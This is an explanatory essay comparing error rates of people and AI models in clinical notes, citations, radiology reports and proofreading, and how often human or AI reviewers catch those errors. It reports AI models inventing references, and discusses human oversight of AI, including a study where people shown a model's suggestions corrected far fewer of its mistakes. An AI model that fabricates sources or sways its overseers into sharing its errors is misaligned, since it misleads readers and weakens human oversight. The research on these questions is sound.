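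| Errors per record | Physicians | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Omissions | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Fabrications | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| All errors | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |

GPT-5.1 made 0.93 more errors per record than the physicians, and omissions accounted for 0.77 of that difference. Fabrications, the errors that AI is best known for, were about equally common in all three groups. One physician's record listed blood-pressure drugs that the patient had never received.

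The count of physicians' fabrications may be too high. The senior physician had been at the bedside, but the evaluators had only the two earlier documents, so they could have mistaken a true observation first made on the ward round for a fabrication. The models had only those documents to draw on.

The same evaluators also scored each record for quality. DeepSeek, which made the most errors, scored highest, with 24.14 points out of 25 against 23.86 for the physicians. Records earned points for a thorough list of alternative diagnoses and a well-argued prognosis, both of which DeepSeek did well, and a missing detail lowered its score only slightly.

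### Weighing errors by harm

One way to deal with unequal errors is to give each kind a weight and add up the results:

total harm = (number of minor errors × 1) + (number of serious errors × *w*)

Suppose that in 100 records a doctor makes 138 errors, 2 of them serious, and a model makes 100 errors, 6 of them serious. The model makes fewer errors overall. If a serious error counts as *w* minor ones, the doctor's total is 136 + 2*w* and the model's is 94 + 6*w*, and these are equal when *w* is 10.5. Anyone who thinks a serious error is more than 10.5 times as bad as a minor one should prefer the doctor.

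Weighting errors by severity can reverse a ranking only if the side with fewer errors makes more of the serious ones. In the ward-round study, the physicians made fewer errors overall, and GPT-5.1's only advantage was 0.04 fewer fabrications per record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1 would match the physicians only if each fabrication counted as much as 24 other errors.

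The evaluators also rated potential harm from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or mild, passing discomfort, 4 means possible permanent harm and 7 means possible death. Averaging these ratings gives one possible death the same weight as seven cases of mild discomfort, which few patients would accept. Counting the records that reach a threshold is safer. Two of the physicians' 256 records scored 4 or more, compared with five of GPT-5.1's and eight of DeepSeek's.

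The researchers concluded that the models produced significantly more of these high-harm records, but that average harm scores did not differ significantly. However, chance alone would produce high-harm counts as uneven as the reported two, five and eight about one time in six. The average harm scores were 0.45 for the physicians, 0.71 for GPT-5.1 and 0.82 for DeepSeek, and with the published spread of scores, chance would almost never produce gaps that large. If those figures are right, the evidence that the models' records were more harmful on average is stronger than the paper claims, and the evidence about the worst records is weaker.

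Severity ratings also depend on who gives them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two leading AI models graded how much the same clinical details mattered. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.18 out of 1. A different pair of models, using a written grading guide, reached 0.66. Two clinicians then regraded 32 findings using the guide. They matched the existing grade on 25 and were never more than one step away.

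### Scattered slips and repeated faults

The physicians' inaccuracies in the ward-round study were mostly slips. One copied "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) as "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart), and others wrote grams instead of milligrams or entered the wrong date. The models' errors were more systematic. DeepSeek rated the severity of the poisoning one point too high in several cases, and both models left out changes in vital signs and abnormal findings from abdominal examinations.

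A slip by one doctor usually affects one patient, while a systematic error in a model affects every similar patient in every hospital that uses it, even if the model's error rate is no higher than the doctors'. If doctors write 10,000 notes a day and make a certain slip in 1% of them, independently of one another, about 100 notes a day will contain it, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. A model that is normally free of this error, but has a 1% chance each day of a fault that puts it in every note, would also average 100 a day over the long run. However, most days would have none and an occasional day would have 10,000.

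One advantage of repeated faults is that fixing the model once fixes them everywhere. They may also be easier to notice, since a pharmacist who sees the same wrong dose ten times in a morning will suspect the software. But repetition doesn't help when each error looks normal on its own, as when a severity score is always one point too high.

The contrast isn't absolute, because people also share habits and models are partly inconsistent. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models the same 67 hard cases four times. The models' consistency between rounds ranged from 0.56 to 0.78, where 1 would mean identical results every time.

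Models and people also made different kinds of mistakes in the same experiment. The models offered between 4.4 and 5.6 possible diagnoses per case, while the 22 gastroenterologists offered 1.4 on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put the right disease first in 49% of cases and had a correct or helpful suggestion on its list in 76%. The gastroenterologists did so in 24% and 30%. When Claude's first answer was wrong, a useful one was often further down its list, but when the doctors were wrong, they had usually not listed one. The models' longer lists explain part of this difference. Specialisation probably matters too, since the doctors did better on digestive diseases than on other cases, while the models did worse on them. One gastroenterologist got 64% of the digestive cases right, compared with Claude's 45%, but with 25 cases the gap could be due to chance.

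### Misquoted sources and invented ones

People and AI systems both make mistakes with references in academic writing, but of different kinds. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of 32,074 claims in medical publications against their cited sources. The sources did not properly support the claim in 16.9% of cases. About half of these errors were major, meaning the source seriously contradicted the claim or had nothing to do with it. In an early study, for example, doctors had written that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited papers that never mentioned the syndrome. One minor error was to write of 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

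Error rates varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Part of the variation arises because some researchers counted errors per claim and others per reference. Papers use each reference about 1.56 times on average, so errors look more common per reference than per claim. Baethge and Jergas converted per-reference rates to per-claim rates, and the converted studies had a rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest, so the overall rate of 16.9% may be too low. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s.

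AI models became notorious for a different mistake, citing papers that don't exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, often by attaching real authors' names to made-up titles. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) gives a range of 18% to 95% across studies, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of these models are now old. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, which tested letters asking insurers to pay for kidney drugs, 27 of the 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote had valid citations. One letter about a drug that lowers phosphate cited a real trial of an anaemia drug. Citing a real paper that doesn't support the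 claim is the kind of mistake people make, and it will presumably account for a larger share of AI citation errors as invented references get rarer.

| | Misstating a real source | Inventing a source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16.9% of claims in published medical papers | Rare |
| AI models | 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools were wrong or unsupported | 18% to 95% of references in studies of mostly older models |

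The legal figures come from Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, and are only roughly comparable to the medical ones because they count whole answers and include errors of any kind. The table also compares finished papers, which co-authors and editors have read, with raw model output. A fair comparison would check human and AI writing for both kinds of error at the same stage.

Some invented references reach print. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Invented references seem to be spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few, according to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). If each affected paper has two invented references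 out of forty, roughly one reference in a thousand in the 2025 papers was invented, which is far below the rate at which people misstate real ones.

Invented references are also much easier to catch than misquotations. Anyone can search for a title in a few seconds, and software can check a whole bibliography this way. Catching a misquotation requires reading the source, which few people do. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a survey of researchers in which 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

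AI reviewers also miss many misquotations. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) altered what papers claimed about their sources, from slightly shifting a number to reversing a conclusion. In 15 astrophysics papers, a system that had to download and read the cited works noticed 47% of these changes, and no other system noticed more than 27%. In 15 machine learning papers, three systems that didn't have to download the sources noticed 58% to 60%, probably because the models had learned that literature in training.

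The errors people notice are a poor sample of all errors. Williams mentions a public database of over 2,293 legal incidents in which AI made things up, such as nonexistent court cases that lawyers cited. An opponent or judge can catch a fake case by looking it up. But if the software misses a ruling that should have decided the matter, the filing looks fine and nobody adds it to a database. Research on human references has a similar gap, because none of the 46 medical studies counted places where a source was missing.

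### Why an omission is hard to see

People normally check a document by asking whether each statement in it is true. This works for commissions and fabrications, but an omission leaves no statement to check. A careful reader can compare a note's statement that a patient has no allergies with the patient's history, but if the note doesn't mention allergies, the reader has to remember that it should. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission in a legal document is to redo the work.

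Fox and colleagues tested how far AI reviewers have this problem. For each of 117 medical consultations, they listed the facts that came up and corrected a note until it contained them. They then made flawed copies, removing one fact from each of 298 and adding or altering one fact in each of the other 202. AI models read the consultation and scored each note. A model that could detect the flaw should score the flawed copy lower than the correct one, and a model that guessed would do so half the time.

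The eight versions of the judge rated the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been omitted. They did worst, no better than chance, when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when the examination section had lost a finding that the conclusion relied on. Such cases are common, because about a third of the facts in the correct notes appeared more than once.

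Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times made little difference. Listing the facts from the consultation and then checking the note for each one helped, because it turned the omission into something a judge could look for. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct ones. This is real progress, but even the second version missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions.

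This matters for comparisons with people because AI judges increasingly count the errors. If reviewers in the ward-round study had overlooked every omission, they would have counted 0.70 errors per record for physicians and 0.86 for GPT-5.1, removing most of the gap. In three human audits of AI scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. In Fox and colleagues' census of scribes, the AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, so the mix of errors they reported partly reflects how they counted.

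Clinicians, like AI systems, leave facts out of their notes. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultations they described. Every note had at least one discrepancy that mattered, and the averages in the two collections were 7 and 11 per note. Missing facts were the most common problem. The count is harsh, since a good short note leaves out many details on purpose.

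### Doctors checking AI drafts

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in AI text. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a planted error, either a factual mistake or a potentially harmful omission.

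epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives the results. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each error properly, so only five to seven of them, or 25% to 35%, caught it. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out with no edits at all. By subtraction, for each faulty draft some four to eight physicians changed something and still left the error in. Most of the physicians liked the drafts, and 75% considered them safe.

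These percentages measure only how well doctors check drafts. Physicians writing the replies themselves would also have made errors, so the study can't show that the drafts made patients worse off. The messages were also invented, and the physicians might have been more careful with their own patients, or less careful at the end of a long day.

In a small study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries with the original documents beside them. They found 50.4% of the omissions unaided, and 60.3% when software highlighted sentences in the original that the summary might have left out. The figure rises to 79.0% if it includes omissions that the software highlighted but the clinician didn't mark. Reviews with the highlights took no longer.

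The highlighting has a drawback that supports Williams's argument. Bedi and colleagues set the software to leave, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions unhighlighted. For long hospital records, this meant highlighting between 62% and 66% of the sentences. A doctor who reads that much of a record to check a summary has done most of the work the summary was meant to save. For short X-ray reports, the share was only 26%.

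### Errors planted in research papers

A researcher who plants errors knows exactly how many there are to find, unlike researchers who estimate misdiagnosis rates. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, ten in each. The AI models found nearly everything in the first attempt, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a paper's main outcome had been calculated.

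Eleven AI systems then reviewed the papers. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, which fits the idea that a model misses the same errors each time. Different models missed different errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that nobody caught were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure taken, along with the details of the study's advance registration, and no system flagged the omission.

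The pattern probably isn't due to chance, even though there were only seven misses. If half of the 100 errors had been deletions, the probability that all seven misses would be deletions by chance would be less than 1 in 100. If 80% had been deletions, it would be about 1 in 5.

Litvak didn't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. The other 441 comments may be valid criticisms of the original papers, nonsense, or a mixture. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, as one would expect if some caught more just by commenting more. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statement, but no people took the test, so this is a guess, and human reviewers vary greatly.

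Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors of three grades, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers, and counted false alarms by having the same systems review clean copies. The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. Detection generally rose with severity, so an overall detection rate understates how often these systems notice the worst errors. But a reviewer could point to every planted error on the page, so the study left out the kind that every system missed in Litvak's test.

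### Finding errors in radiology reports

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest apparent gap between AI and people at noticing errors. The model Qwen3 and three radiologists read 300 reports on scans, looking for contradictions, confusions of left and right, wrong words and similar faults. Qwen3 found 96% of the 335 errors, while radiologists with ten, six and three years of experience found 67%, 53% and 45% respectively.

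The researchers drew the 300 reports from a collection of 95,582 that two senior radiologists had already examined. The radiologists had seen only the text, without the scans, so an error meant something wrong within the report, and leaving out a tumour couldn't count as one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover reading scans, which is a radiologist's main job.

The selection of reports also made the test harder for people. In the hospital's normal routine, a junior radiologist drafts each report and a senior one reviews it, so mistakes that people catch easily were mostly gone before the test began. When one of the two examiners flagged a report, the other had also flagged it about 79% of the time. If they overlooked errors independently, both would have missed around 4% of the faulty reports, and more if some errors are hard for everyone. Errors that both examiners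 missed couldn't enter the test.

All 300 reports contained errors, so the comparison couldn't measure how often readers raised false alarms on clean reports. Readers had to put each error into one of five categories, and a radiologist who noticed a contradiction but called it a wrong word got no credit. The widely quoted 96% counts only the errors found, so a reader who named all five categories for every report would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues also calculated a separate, stricter score that penalises extra categories.

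The full collection gives a better idea of the model's false alarms. Only 4.6% of the reports had an error, and Qwen3 flagged 99% of those. About one in ten of its alarms was false. Using the earlier symbols, where *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

About 90% of Qwen3's alarms would have been correct if it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the clean reports. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about half of its alarms would have been false. Other AI proofreaders have raised too many false alarms. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), adding steps that included a recheck of each alarm cut the number of reports needing a person's attention from 192 to 88 out of 1,000, without finding fewer errors. Nobody measured how often the three radiologists would have flagged clean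 reports, so their comparison with Qwen3 covers only the errors each found.

Other tests of the same skill gave quite different results:

| Errors in the test | AI models | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 335 errors that routine review had missed | Qwen3 96% | 67%, 53%, 45% |
| Common slips added to 200 reports | GPT-4 83% | Seniors 89%, others 80% |
| 1,024 reports, each with one serious error added | GPT-4.1 67%, Llama 3.3 54% | Not tested |

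The second row is a study by Gertz and colleagues, described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, in which the senior radiologists did better than the model. The third row is *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, by Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026). They planted errors that could hurt a patient, such as a brain lesion on the wrong side, and physical impossibilities, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 detected fewer than half of the impossibilities, although the researchers thought any radiologist would spot them at once.

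Much of the difference between the rows must come from the models, since GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are several generations old. But the radiologists also scored lower on errors that their colleagues had already missed (45% to 67%) than on errors that researchers had added (80% to 89%). People look considerably worse at proofreading when the test leaves out the errors that other people have already caught.

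### Do people overlook omissions more than other errors?

In Fox and colleagues' tests, AI judges were clearly worse at catching omissions than factual mistakes, but the evidence about people conflicts. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes, and suggest that the weakness is characteristic of machines. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and medicine, argues instead that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify because they have to recognise what is absent.

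Biro's study is too small to settle whether the type of error affects how often physicians catch it. With four planted errors and 20 physicians, there were only 80 chances to catch an error. If two of the errors were omissions, each type had 40 chances, and the study could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points between the types. The errors may also have differed in difficulty for reasons unrelated to their type.

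The results for the radiologists in Wang's test are mixed. The test grouped omissions with contradictions and compared them with simpler factual slips, such as left-right confusions. The most experienced radiologist found 62% of the omissions and contradictions and 70% of the simpler slips. The other two did better on omissions and contradictions. One found 58% of them and 49% of the slips, and the other found 51% and 41%. But an omission in that test meant that one part of the report mentioned a finding and another part didn't, so a reader could find it by comparing the two parts. Qwen3 found 96% of these omissions, which suggests that models can spot an omission when the text contains something to compare it with.

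Whether reviewers can see the original documents may explain much of the disagreement about which errors they notice. Reviewers who have the original, like the clinicians in Bedi's study, can check for missing information, though those clinicians still found only half of it. Reviewers who have only the finished text must rely on their knowledge of what such a document should contain, which experienced doctors do better than new ones. A direct test would give the same reviewers omissions and false statements of equal severity, with the original documents available for half of the cases.

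## How many mistakes survive the checks that follow?

Most professional work passes through other people's hands before it can hurt anyone. A pharmacist reads the prescription, an editor reads the article and a supervisor reads the report. Comparisons of error rates usually count mistakes before these checks, but patients and readers suffer only from the ones that remain afterwards. The residual error rate is the rate of errors left after all the checks. With one check it is

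residual error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

where the catch rate is the share of errors that the check finds and corrects. Suppose people make a mistake in 5% of cases and their colleagues catch 60% of those mistakes. That leaves 2.0%. If an AI system makes a mistake in 3% of cases and reviewers catch only 20% of them, 2.4% are left. The system makes two-fifths fewer mistakes than people do, but more of them get through. Reviewers would have to catch a third of its mistakes for the two to come out equal.

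Reviewers plausibly catch only a small share of AI errors, since they overlook many omissions and most of the doctors in Biro's study failed to fix errors planted in AI drafts. But they could also catch a larger share of AI errors than of human errors, for instance if they trust software less than they trust a colleague.

Checking can also create errors, because a reviewer sometimes "corrects" an answer that was right. If *d* is the share of right answers that the review spoils, the formula becomes

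residual error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − error rate) × *d*

Right answers are so much more common than wrong ones that even a small *d* matters. If reviewers make 1% of the system's right answers wrong, they add almost 1 percentage point of new errors while removing only 0.6 points of old ones. The final error rate is 3.4%, compared with 3% without review.

### Medication errors in two Boston hospitals

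Hospitals measured catch rates for human mistakes long before anyone asked about AI. In 1993 a team studied 4,031 adult admissions to 11 wards of two Boston teaching hospitals over six months. Nurse investigators visited each ward at least once a day, asked staff about mistakes and read every patient's chart. Whenever they found a possible error, a colleague from the same profession interviewed the people involved. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, counted 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have done so, and recorded where in the process each one happened:

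| Stage | Errors | Caught in time | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) | 67 |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 (33%) | 27 |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 (34%) | 25 |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) | 124 |
| All stages | 334 | 91 (27%) | 243 |

Errors in ordering drugs and in giving them were about equally common, but almost twice as many of the errors in giving them went uncaught. Nurses made 86% of all catches, including 55 of the 63 ordering errors that were caught. When a nurse made the mistake, there was usually nobody left to notice. The companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reports a catch rate of 0% for errors in giving drugs.

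Catch rates also depend on when the mistake happens. Staff caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered (70%), but only 2 of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug (6%). Pharmacists and nurses could catch the mistakes of an AI system that wrote the orders, but almost nobody could catch those of one that controlled the infusion pumps. At these catch rates, the pump system would need an error rate about a third of the ordering system's to let through as few mistakes.

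These catch rates are rougher than they look. The investigators probably missed some catches, since a pharmacist who calls a doctor to fix a dose may forget about it by the afternoon, and this would make the rates too low. They also missed errors that nobody noticed and that left no trace in the chart, which makes the rates too high. Leape and colleagues could also count one mistake several times. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they counted an error at the ordering, dispensing and giving stages, because the pharmacist and the nurse had each had a chance to stop it. Some of the 126 errors at the last stage were therefore failures to catch an earlier mistake.

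Catch rates also vary widely between hospitals. *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events* reports that staff treating children at an Ethiopian hospital in 2014 caught only 20 of 235 ordering errors (8.5%), although they caught about 70% of the few copying and dispensing errors. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* reports that staff in Japan intercepted 12% of the errors that could have caused harm but didn't. The comparable share in Boston was 37%. The studies defined errors somewhat differently, which may account for part of the gap. Still, if the same AI system wrote orders in Boston and Ethiopia with the same error rate, roughly half of its mistakes might reach patients in Boston and nine-tenths in Ethiopia.

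### Two judges who make the same mistakes

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most errors but has holes, such as a tired nurse or a missing allergy record. A patient comes to harm only when an error passes through a hole in every slice. Several mediocre slices can make a good barrier if their holes are in different places, but extra slices add very little if the holes line up.

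Error correlation measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. Give each judge a 1 for every case they get wrong and a 0 for every case they get right. The correlation between the two lists, written φ, is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. If the judges have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

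With unrelated errors, only the product *p*₁*p*₂ remains. Everything after the plus sign is extra overlap.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) assumes that people and AI models miss hazards independently, which leaves out the extra overlap between their mistakes. It responds to the LabSafety Bench paper, which tested how well AI models spot laboratory hazards and judged current models unsafe to use because none scored above 70%. Radpour objects that a laboratory wouldn't rely on the model alone. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and a model spots 60%, Radpour calculates that both will miss only 20% × 40% = 8% of them, and concludes that even a weak model makes the laboratory much safer.

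The argument against judging models in isolation is a good one, but the 8% holds only if the errors are unrelated. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured a φ of 0.41 between people and AI models. Their tasks had nothing to do with laboratories, so the last column below is only an illustration of what that much overlap would do to Radpour's three scenarios:

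| Researcher misses | Model misses | Both miss, unrelated errors | Both miss, φ = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 16% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 14% |
| 50% (night shift) | 30% | 15% | 24% |

In the top row, the model cuts missed hazards from 20% to 16% instead of 8%, a third of the expected improvement. At a φ of 0.61, the model would miss every hazard that the researcher missed, so adding it would catch no additional hazards.

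Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the model uncritically, and calls this the most dangerous case. But he expects the errors of a model that only gives advice to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. The calculation also depends on the researcher acting on every correct warning. Radpour treats false warnings as a minor nuisance, but people who get too many of them may stop reading the correct ones.

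### People and AI models on 3,957 questions

Shi and colleagues tested whether people can catch the mistakes of the AI systems they oversee. They collected 3,957 questions from eight existing or adapted test sets. Some asked whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, others whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous order, and others were about facts or cultural customs. In July and August 2026, 416 people recruited online gave 35,613 answers, some with help from an AI model. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human one, so the human baseline measures groups of three rather than individuals. On the 1,227 questions about culture, for example, the groups got 71% right and individuals 60%.

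The main AI comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was well behind the strongest models by then. Without help, people got 62.5% of the questions right and Sonnet got 65.3%:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions (37.5% × 34.7%), but both were wrong on 22%. This gives a correlation (φ) of 0.39 over all the questions. The published figure of 0.41 comes from the questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing.

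People were still a useful check. Someone who always chose the right answer when either Sonnet or the person had it would have scored 78.0%, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone. A second AI model was less useful. Sonnet's errors were correlated with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (φ = 0.60), and people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight test sets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall. A less accurate reviewer can therefore be a better choice if they make different mistakes.

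In practice, nobody knows which side is right when they disagree, and Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to tell. Always following the human committee would fix the 12.7% of cases where only the committee is right but introduce errors in the 15.5% where only Sonnet is right, so it would do worse than Sonnet alone. They tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the better side. Confident mistakes caused much of the trouble. On the dangerous robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, and a rule that chose the more consistent side then discarded 39 correct human answers.

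### What happened when the model helped

Other participants answered the same questions with help. One kind of help came from Sonnet, which offered up to three possible answers in random order with a short argument for each. The table compares people with and without it. Shi and colleagues published the overall scores and the scores on questions Sonnet got wrong, and the other rows follow from their figures:

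| | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Right when Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People and Sonnet both wrong | 22% | 28% |
| φ | 0.39 | 0.62 |

The overall score hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. Their own errors now overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's did, so people had lost most of their advantage over a second model as reviewers. The other kind of help came from Gemini, which split each question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

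People moved towards Sonnet's favourite answer even though they couldn't see which one it was. When that answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, participants who chose from the list seldom picked the right one, and did so only 11% of the time on the questions about deceptive chatbots. Sonnet probably argued better for the answer it believed. In one question, people had to guess which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The replies made the same points about music and hormones, but one ended by asking about a film. All three people working alone correctly chose that reply. In its notes, Sonnet called the film question out of place, and all three people who read the notes chose the other reply. The film had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the participants nor Sonnet could see.

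Shi and colleagues warn that this part of the study is observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. All the unassisted answers about robots came from only 11 people, so one or two unusually good ones could have affected the result. The models that helped people also couldn't search the web, while the versions tested alone could on two of the test sets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered human accuracy by 26 points. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from bad advice rather than misplaced trust. But the fall on questions the model got wrong was large for both kinds of help, and it fits what happened to the doctors who edited AI drafts. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

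The 22% describes tasks chosen to be hard for AI. The team kept a test set only if their screening model got less than 70% of a sample right, which was sensible for their purpose because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. They left out a test of spotting hidden flaws in computer code, on which the screening model got 95.8% right, so people and the model could both have been wrong on at most 4.2% of the questions.

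Their first analysis contained a mistake that anyone building a human baseline could make. On one test set, answers from an earlier study had ended up in the unassisted group, giving it about seven people per question, compared with about three in the assisted groups. The larger committee made unassisted people look better relative to assisted people than they really were. The researchers removed the extra answers.

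### Who checks, and how hard they look

Using a single catch rate for all human reviewers hides the differences between them. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by David Dobolyi and others that compared six facial-recognition programs with nearly 4,000 people, who had also taken a standard test of recognising faces. The programs agreed most with the people who scored highest on the test. Dobolyi concludes that an average person may be no better than the program, so organisations should measure how good their reviewers are.

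The study measured how often people agreed with the programs, not how many of the programs' mistakes they caught. Skilled reviewers, who see faces much as the programs do, might also share the programs' errors, but high agreement alone doesn't show this, because agreement also rises when reviewers are right more often. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. On yes-or-no questions, it will agree about 90% of the time with a person who is right 95% of the time, and about 73% of the time with one who is right 75% of the time. Employers can judge a reviewer's usefulness only from cases where the program is wrong. The earlier face-recognition study is more relevant to them because it compared human-machine pairs with the machine alone, and a quarter of the pairs did worse.

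Reviewers also adjust their effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks a draft for one important mistake. The longer they look, the less likely it is that a mistake remains, and so the less the next minute of looking is worth. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute costs more than it is expected to save. If κ is the average number of minutes needed to find a mistake that is there, *c* the cost of missing it and *R* the cost of repairing it, both in minutes, the reviewer stops when the chance of a remaining mistake falls to

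κ / (*c* − *R*)

This formula doesn't include the draft's error rate. In Lijo's example, finding a mistake takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600, so the reviewer stops when the remaining chance of a mistake falls to 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain a mistake, the reviewer checks for about 9 minutes and catches 83% of the mistakes. If better software cuts the rate to 3%, the reviewer checks for about 6 minutes and catches 72%. The residual error rate is 0.85% either way. Better software therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate is so low that checking isn't worthwhile.

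The number of mistakes that survive depends on whether the reviewer knows how good the drafts are. A reviewer who believes that software with a 5% error rate is ten times better than it is wouldn't check anything, and all of the errors would get through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures to verify, against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a single AI model that had been given explicit costs, so the experiment is weak evidence about people. Human reviewers often don't bear the consequences of the mistakes they miss, which gives them a reason to check even less.

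### A simulated check on food benefits

Some forecasts of what AI could do depend entirely on assumed catch rates. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated how American states could make fewer mistakes in paying food benefits. From October 2027, any state whose overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of its benefits will have to cover part of the cost of those benefits, which could mean hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In the simulation, a caseworker decides how much a household should get, an AI model compares the decision with the documents and flags any mismatch, and an experienced colleague checks each flag before the money goes out.

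Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. Together these give a catch rate of 64%, but only for errors that show up in the documents, such as a mistyped wage. If an applicant never mentions a job, the AI has nothing to flag. If a third of a state's errors are of that kind, the catch rate for all errors falls to 43%.

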